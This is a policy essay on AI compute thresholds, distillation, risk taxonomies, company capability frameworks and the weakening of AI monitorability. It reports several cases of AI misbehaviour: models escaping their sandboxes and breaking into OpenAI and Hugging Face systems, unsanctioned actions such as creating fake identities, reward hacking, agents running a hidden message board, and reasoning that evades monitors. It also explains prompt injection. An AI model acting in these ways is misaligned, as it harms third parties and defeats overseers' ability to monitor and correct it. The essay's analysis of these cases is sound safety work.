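In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Whether or not that is true, the technique, called distillation, is common. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model can learn from those answers much of what it would otherwise have to learn from raw text.

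The EU's guidelines count some of this work. Suppose a company has a private model with 500 billion parameters that took 10^26 operations to train. The company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them.

1. Writing the solutions takes only forward runs, at two operations per parameter per token: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24.
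2. Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23.
3. The company must count both, a total of 1.12 × 10^24. If it had written ten trillion tokens and kept the best trillion, it would also have to count the discarded nine, and the total would be just over 10^25.
4. It need not count the 10^26 operations that trained the large model.

Compute used to write solutions that are already public doesn't count either, because the Commission thinks developers could not tell those solutions from other public text. If the solutions were public, the small model's total would be only 1.2 × 10^23. If the company bought the solutions from somebody else's chatbot, the compute used to write them should count as long as they are private. But the company has no good way of knowing how much compute that was, since the chatbot's owner rarely publishes its number of parameters.

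Leaving out the large model's training is presumably a practical choice, since counting it would put many small models over the threshold. As a result, the legal count covers only a small part of the computation behind the small model's ability. New York's legislature tried another approach in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute had cost more than $5 million. The governor and legislators later agreed to rewrite the act to resemble California's.

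The European Commission's *General FAQ* has a separate threshold for ordinary modification. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes legally responsible as its provider only if the work takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 9 × 10^24 operations, that is 3 × 10^24, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. Few companies will ever do this, as the Commission intends.

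### Training after the first phase

Language models used to be trained mostly to predict text, with a little more training afterwards to make them follow instructions. Developers now also put them through long periods of reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked this way.

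The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1, around 5% of the cost of V3's final run. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For the model at 9 × 10^24 operations, an extra 5% brings the total to 9.45 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the compute brings it to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

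Drafters partly foresaw this. The EU counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, with listed exceptions such as the training of auxiliary models that score its attempts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes a similar rule from SB 53, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

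A bigger difficulty than counting the operations is that the total no longer predicts a model's abilities as well as it did. The curve that OpenAI found in 2020 described text prediction. An operation spent on checked attempts at mathematics problems may add much more mathematical ability than one spent on more web pages, and very little of any other ability. Two models with the same total can therefore have quite different abilities. A developer can also keep training a model after its release and may cross the compute threshold during an update, which weakens the claim that everyone can know a model's legal class in advance.

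### Computation while answering

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, drew attention to a further way of using computation, in which the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It usually does better on hard problems if it can write more steps. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to answer a question about a sore throat in 500 tokens, and about 10^16 with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Training took 9 × 10^24 operations either way, so the law classifies the model identically.

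The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The model solved 76% of the puzzles with a moderate budget and 88% with 172 times as much computation, without further training. The extra computation was expensive for a gain of 12 points, but a government or criminal group with one very valuable problem might pay for it. A user can also run many copies of a model at once, which thresholds based on training compute don't measure.

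Heim and Koessler point out that a rule can instead apply to anyone who has large computing facilities, which can be used to run models as well as train them. The 2023 executive order contained such a rule, which required reports on any cluster of connected chips that could perform 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days. This rule would have been more useful for later models, but it lapsed with the rest of the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

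### A filter or a measure of danger

The researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in July 2024, before o1, V3 or R1 appeared. She thought them short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. If governments insisted on thresholds, she preferred ones that adjust automatically, such as a threshold set relative to the other models released that year. Heim and Koessler acknowledge her warning that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

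They consider training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend the threshold as an initial filter that regulators should use to decide which models to examine. In their view, tests of a model should then determine what safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warns against basing high-stakes decisions on it. It also treats capability thresholds and risk thresholds as separate tools with different purposes.

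The defence of the threshold as a filter works well for harmless models above it, but less well for dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and the tests can then show that the model is harmless. Nobody has to test a dangerous model below the threshold, so the second stage never happens. Better algorithms, distillation and computation while answering all increase the number of dangerous models below the threshold.

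The EU's rule can partly correct such mistakes. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, using criteria in an annex to the Act, and a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that it is an exception. California defines a frontier model by training compute alone.

Hooker was right about how fast the relationship between compute and risk would change, as DeepSeek-V3 showed within six months. But compute still ranks models of the same date fairly well, because a company with better algorithms and more chips can use both. The strongest models of 2026 came from the developers with the most chips. The thresholds therefore still identify the leading developers reasonably well, but they work poorly for finding every model with a given dangerous ability.

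This explains why some people call 10^25 too low while others could fairly call it too high. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would use that threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his later argument that leading models now use roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He is right that the most advanced models now use more than 10^25. But if GPT-4's abilities were worth testing in 2023, a start-up's model with the same abilities is worth testing now, and training it may take far less than 10^25.

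### Who can move the line

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, describes the choice of a compute threshold as one between burdening fairly benign models and missing dangerous ones. Most of the laws were written on the assumption that their threshold will need to change, but they make different people responsible for changing it.

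| Threshold | Who can change it | When | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | Regularly, as needed | No, the department proposed a reporting rule but never finished it |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | No, as of October 2026 |
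| EU guidelines, 10^23 | The Commission alone | Whenever it sees a need | Only between the draft and the final text |
| California, 10^26 | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Advice every year, the first by 1 January 2027 | No |
| New York, 10^26 | The legislature | Whenever it passes an amendment | No, as of October 2026 |

Of these thresholds, only the Commission's line for general-purpose models has changed, and it was the easiest to change because nobody had to vote on it. The draft guidelines set it at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). Within three months the Commission raised it tenfold, because it decided that the small research models the draft had relied on, trained by universities and non-profit groups, were not typical of what the Act was meant to cover.

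The EU's more important threshold has been harder to change. Article 51 of the AI Act says the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

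The Commission has some reason to be cautious. Developers need to know in advance whether the duties will apply to them, and no new threshold would satisfy everybody. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring it back towards the frontier but exempt older models that are still as dangerous as before. Lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would extend the duties to many small companies. The Act doesn't clearly settle which the Commission should prefer, because it describes systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models but also requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

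An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The Department of Technology instead makes recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. This keeps the decision with elected members but will probably be slower, since even a correction everyone accepts needs a new act.

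SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations does well on all three, and tests of ability generally do worse, so the department has a reason to keep compute as the measure even if the threshold changes. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of California's law. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, the department might well have to recommend lowering California's threshold tenfold.

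California's government has moved towards rules that depend less on size. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals for baseline standards covering all AI companies, and for powers to order the shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap AI that can design its own successor. The last power would depend on what an AI system can do, so it could apply to a model of any size. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. The Department of Technology's first report on the 10^26 threshold is due on 1 January.

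## 2014–2026: risk categories across changes of architecture

A count of operations is only a proxy for danger, but researchers have also listed the dangers themselves. Three of these lists can be compared with systems built after they were published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published one in a book in 2014, a group of machine learning researchers published another in 2016, and a team based mainly at DeepMind published the third in 2021. Over the same period, the typical advanced system changed from a program that learned one game or task to a general-purpose language model.

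### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out to study accidents without invoking superintelligent machines, which they thought made the discussion needlessly speculative. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The designer might have given the system the wrong objective, or the right objective but one that was impractical to check often. The system might also have learned from too little or unsuitable experience. They drew five problems from these possible causes and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

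| Problem | What the robot does | Closest match in language models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Agents break into another company's computers during a test |
| Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess | Coding models write the expected answers into their programs |
| Scalable oversight | Must tell rubbish from belongings but can seldom ask | People cannot check all the work that agents produce |
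| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out methods | Models learn by trial and error with real software tools |
| Distributional shift | Uses office methods on a factory floor | Skill on checkable tasks carries over only partly to judgment |

Reward hacking has the closest match. Engineers reward a coding model when its program passes certain tests, but they want a program that works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models have tried to find the scoring functions inside test software, searched online for existing solutions and written correct answers straight into their code. AISI calls this cheating, but does not necessarily mean that the models intended to deceive. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, which makes the other problems harder to measure.

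Side effects arise because an objective covers only part of the world. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it will knock over a vase whenever that saves time, and nobody can list in advance every object it should avoid damaging. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for general ways to penalise disruption. One candidate was to penalise "empowerment", which measures in bits how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. They pointed out that an agent can have low empowerment and still be able to do great harm. An agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes has two options, pressing it or not, so its empowerment is only log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

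In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

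The category fits these cases, but most of the 2016 remedies don't, because they were meant for a robot that couldn't read. Engineers can tell a language model in words to stay inside the test, and it has learned from large amounts of text what people object to. The remaining problem is whether it complies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment that placed decoy targets around very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, the GPT-5.6 Sol model went for the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra model never did. OpenAI describes such attempts as cheating, so they also count as reward hacking.

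Oversight now takes more work than the robot example suggested. A person can tell a sweet wrapper from a phone at a glance but may need days to check what an agent wrote in an hour. OpenAI now automates most of its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts staff to likely serious violations, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

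For several years, safe exploration seemed not to apply to language models, because a model that learns by predicting the next word of existing text does not try things out. The problem returned when developers began using reinforcement learning on tasks that involve running code, since a model trained this way tries things and learns from the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of this training for two weeks and required stronger isolation for code that models write. Anyone who had removed safe exploration from the list in 2020 because the leading method no longer explored would have had to put it back.

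Distributional shift is a change between the conditions of training and those of use. Its fit to language models is the hardest to judge, since a model trained on much of the web meets few subjects that are completely new to it. The review *AI in 2025* argues that progress is still consistent with training that covers more and more situations, rather than with models that generalise far beyond them. Language models can also face a shift between a test and real use that the robot example did not include, because a model, unlike the robot, can sometimes tell from the wording of a task that it is being tested.

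### What the robot hid

Amodei and colleagues did not claim their list was complete. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness but did not cover it. They also thought systems that only give people recommendations usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Chatbots began as systems of that kind, and three of the best-known problems with chatbots are missing from the list.

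In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. A model asked to summarise the email may instead follow the hidden instructions and forward the user's other messages to a stranger. The cleaning robot could not have this problem, because its objective came from a reward function that its designer wrote, and its camera images of the office could not change that objective. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has to distinguish between them.

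A robot that asserts nothing can't fabricate answers either. But a model trained to predict likely text can produce a plausible court case as easily as a real one. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Training towards ordinary test scores makes this worse because it teaches a model to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance.

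Flattery became notorious in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had started praising users excessively. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement. In the robot example, asking a person was the reliable check but could not be done often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a robot that hides from people so that they can't report new messes, but not one that learns to please the person it asks.

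Guessing and flattery both exploit a gap between what designers reward and what they want, so they fit the definition of reward hacking, which is broader than the example used to illustrate it. But somebody has to notice them first, and people looking for dangers tend to look for things that resemble the example. Prompt injection falls outside the five problems because it needs an attacker, and none of them involves one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still explained AI safety with the cleaning robot, although the assistants it studied mostly converse. It also mentioned a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that had widened the subject to include monitoring and systemic effects.

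### Superintelligence and chatbots

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more capable than people, and its argument does not depend on one technique. Bostrom considered simulated brains and enhanced human brains as well as AI programs. He argued that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself, resist changes to that goal and acquire resources, so even a machine built to make paperclips could endanger everyone. The argument has remained relevant because it applies to any agent that pursues a goal, whatever the agent is made of. In 2025, OpenAI's list of abilities to research still included resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.

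He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. This warning applies to current tests. Astra's perfect record with the decoys could mean that it respects limits or that it recognises decoys. The result proves neither, though the first explanation is simpler.

*Superintelligence* fits language models less well on how machines acquire values. Bostrom thought programmers would struggle to give a machine human values before it became too capable to correct. Language models gain detailed knowledge of those values from text while they are still fairly weak, although, as he insisted, understanding what people want is different from caring about it. The book doesn't cover models that invent court cases or flatter users, which is reasonable given its subject.

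In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination and leaks of private information to environmental costs, and marked each as observed or only anticipated. The risks included false answers and people's tendency to trust a chatbot too much because it seems human. They began the report in autumn 2020 and finished it the following summer. They called it "a snapshot in time" and expected others to update it.

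"Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" (2021) illustrates each risk with an invented exchange in which a person types something and the model replies. In that format, the model does harm through its words, or a malicious user does harm with its help. An agent that breaks into a company when nobody asked it to has no obvious place among the paper's 21 risks. The paper excludes superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, models that combine language with vision or robotics, and abilities thought to be several years away. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had featured a machine that acted but hardly talked. Neither list includes prompt injection, which is most dangerous in a system that both talks and acts.

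### The companies' thresholds

The companies that build the strongest models use a narrower kind of list, made up of capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the company commits to extra safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

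| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the making of one without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction |
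| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very good mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or brings a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards against the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

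Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover similar risks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, and for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic now also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework included thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also addressed models that might use reasoning to get around human control.

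None of these thresholds mentions neural networks or relies on training compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's legal duties, explains that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The areas covered have changed, though, for reasons that have little to do with technology. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework of December 2023 and stopped in 2025, while the companion document covers harmful manipulation to comply with European and Californian rules.

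### Weights that stay the same

When a company tests a model against a threshold, it tests one set of weights and then relies on the result while people use those weights. Companies do expect some change, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests advanced models, lists evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment among the common features. But this kind of schedule suits a model that changes only when its developer changes it.

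In 2025, researchers at MIT described a language model that writes its own training examples and updates its weights from them. A Google team has designed networks with a memory that keeps learning while the model reads. Suppose a company supplied such a model to a hundred hospitals, and each copy learned from its hospital's patients and staff. After a month there would be a hundred different models, and the company's test results would not be exactly right for any of them. Most would differ only in trivial ways, such as in what they had learned about which antibiotics the local pharmacy stocks. But a copy that had learned from a laboratory's work on dangerous bacteria could cross a risk threshold that the original had not reached, and no one would be scheduled to check.

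A product whose model has frozen weights can still save notes in one session and use them in later ones. The French Constitutional Council's 2018 concern about programs that revise their own rules may prove a better guide to this problem than the EU's definition of AI, in which learning after deployment makes no difference.

### A release date

The Hugging Face break-in involved models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's 2025 framework addressed such models by requiring security controls during development at the High level, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability, but its main checkpoint was release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had underestimated the model that escaped, and so nobody was running the new monitoring on it.

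Models are also increasingly useful before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A model that speeds up the design of its successor has a large effect on the world before customers can use it.

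OpenAI has largely given up this assumption. In August 2026 it said that most of its framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" that framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review between stages. All this came after the break-in, although OpenAI had described the danger in its 2025 text.

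### One model at a time

The thresholds are defined by what "the model" can do, but developers increasingly run many copies together, and the group can do things that one copy can't. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes the whole job correctly in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. If other copies check each step and allow up to three tries, the chance that at least one try at a step succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the chance of completing the whole job correctly rises to 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%.

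The team uses the same weights as a single copy, so testing one copy alone would greatly underestimate the danger. The calculation does overstate how well the team would perform, because it assumes that the checkers never make mistakes and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. These assumptions are closer to the truth for code, which either runs or doesn't, than for a judgment about which experiment to try.

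Agents also affect one another in ways nobody designed. Axios reports that some had built their own message board, which researchers discovered only later. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model", which could cover a team of agents if a tester counted the other agents as tools. The framework also mentions models that collude with the models overseeing them, though only as a subject for research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a related experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that it was pursuing an extra task. The relative strength of the two models affected how often the reviewer was right, which suggests that a result from one pair should not be assumed to hold for another.

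### Reasoning that people can read

Many checks on whether a model is hiding something depend on visible reasoning, which in turn depends on how current models work. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing the next one. If a problem needs more steps, the model writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps, and a monitor can read them too.

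When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. In early 2025, Google DeepMind proposed using an automatic monitor to check the explicit reasoning of models that might undermine human control, but said it might need other safeguards once a model could reason effectively without the monitor detecting it.

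Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. In December 2024, researchers at Meta had already published a method that feeds a model's internal numbers back into it instead of turning them into words. A decision to use that method widely would leave a text monitor with little to read.

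A model's reasoning can also become hidden without any new design. In May 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn in *Loss of Oversight* that many of the properties that make oversight possible were likely to erode. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of these properties were weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

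According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Long tasks probably still force models to write things down, but the amount they can do without writing has grown roughly sevenfold.

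OpenAI's detectors start from a network's internal activity, so they could still work without written reasoning. But engineers have to fit such detectors to a particular network, and the later stages of the system examine any available reasoning along with the model's actions. Monitoring only actions requires fewer assumptions about the machine but reveals less, because a harmful plan can begin with ordinary steps.

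### Measurements that wear out

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls a time horizon. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why these estimates were getting difficult to make. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

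The model had succeeded at nearly every task in the set. Only a few tasks were long enough to be hard, and the times humans would need for some of those were guesses, so the estimate depended on a handful of results. Its interval therefore ranged from almost no improvement on the previous record of about five hours to a thirteenfold improvement.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did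 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measurements of AI on real work disagree with measurements on set tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's method with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. These ratios shouldn't be taken too literally, because the projections rest on a chain of estimates and internal research is messier than any benchmark. But if the two methods disagree by even a factor of ten, a threshold that depends on automating a researcher's work could seem close by one method and remote by the other.

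OpenAI had a similar problem when testing for cyberattack ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included the answers, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. The replacement will have the same weakness once a later model trains on text from that summer.

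### Do the categories carry over?

There is a strong case that categories of harm or ability don't need to change with the technology. Helping a novice make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether the help comes from an expert system, a neural network or something nobody has invented yet. Testers can also apply these categories without knowing a system's purpose. The EU's risk tiers depended on purpose, which made them awkward to apply to general-purpose models.

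The best evidence is that OpenAI's thresholds worked on a model that didn't exist when the company wrote them. In April 2025, OpenAI warned in its framework that a model combining High cyber ability with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's agents got past such controls in 2026. OpenAI then applied its 2025 definition of Critical, unchanged, to Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the definition. By September, experts had watched Astra turn previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition.

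The difficulty lies in the tests rather than the definitions, but OpenAI's framework links the two. An ability can become a tracked category, with thresholds and mandatory safeguards, only if it is "measurable". In 2025, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards were only research categories. Some still lacked good measurements, and others threatened the safeguards instead of causing severe harm directly. OpenAI planned responses to them, such as an extra safeguards report for highly capable models. But the break-in combined an ability that OpenAI tracked with others that it was only researching, so how strictly a danger was treated depended partly on how well it could be measured.

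A test can also favour one architecture without naming it, like the hospital rule that every diagnostic program must print its rules. Testers who rely on written reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance may find nothing wrong with a model that writes none. In this case, the fallback in OpenAI's framework is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. But testers usually estimate that bound from similar models, and there may be none for a really new design.

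Capability thresholds have an advantage over statutory definitions because their tests are easier to replace. METR built harder tasks within months, and OpenAI replaced ExploitBench in a single summer, while legislators have needed years to correct a definition. But when a new kind of system appears, the old tests will still be in use, and a low score may mean either that the system is harmless or that the test no longer suits it. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke out even though it was built in much the same way as its predecessors.

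OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August suggests one answer. The company acted because it could not rule out the dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. This rule depends on what testers know rather than on how the machine works. Testers would know less about a new architecture, so the rule would be stricter, at least at first. Following it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and a developer under pressure could always decide that it had ruled out enough. At about the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause provided that it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

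Outsiders could check such judgments if they had enough access. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would place assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. Much depends on the terms of access. In METR's earlier work at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers can see METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

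OpenAI's proposed safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough, could address architecture more directly than a threshold does. An argument that relies on visible reasoning or frozen weights would have to include that assumption as a step, which the company would have to replace if the next model worked differently. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration for now. It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.
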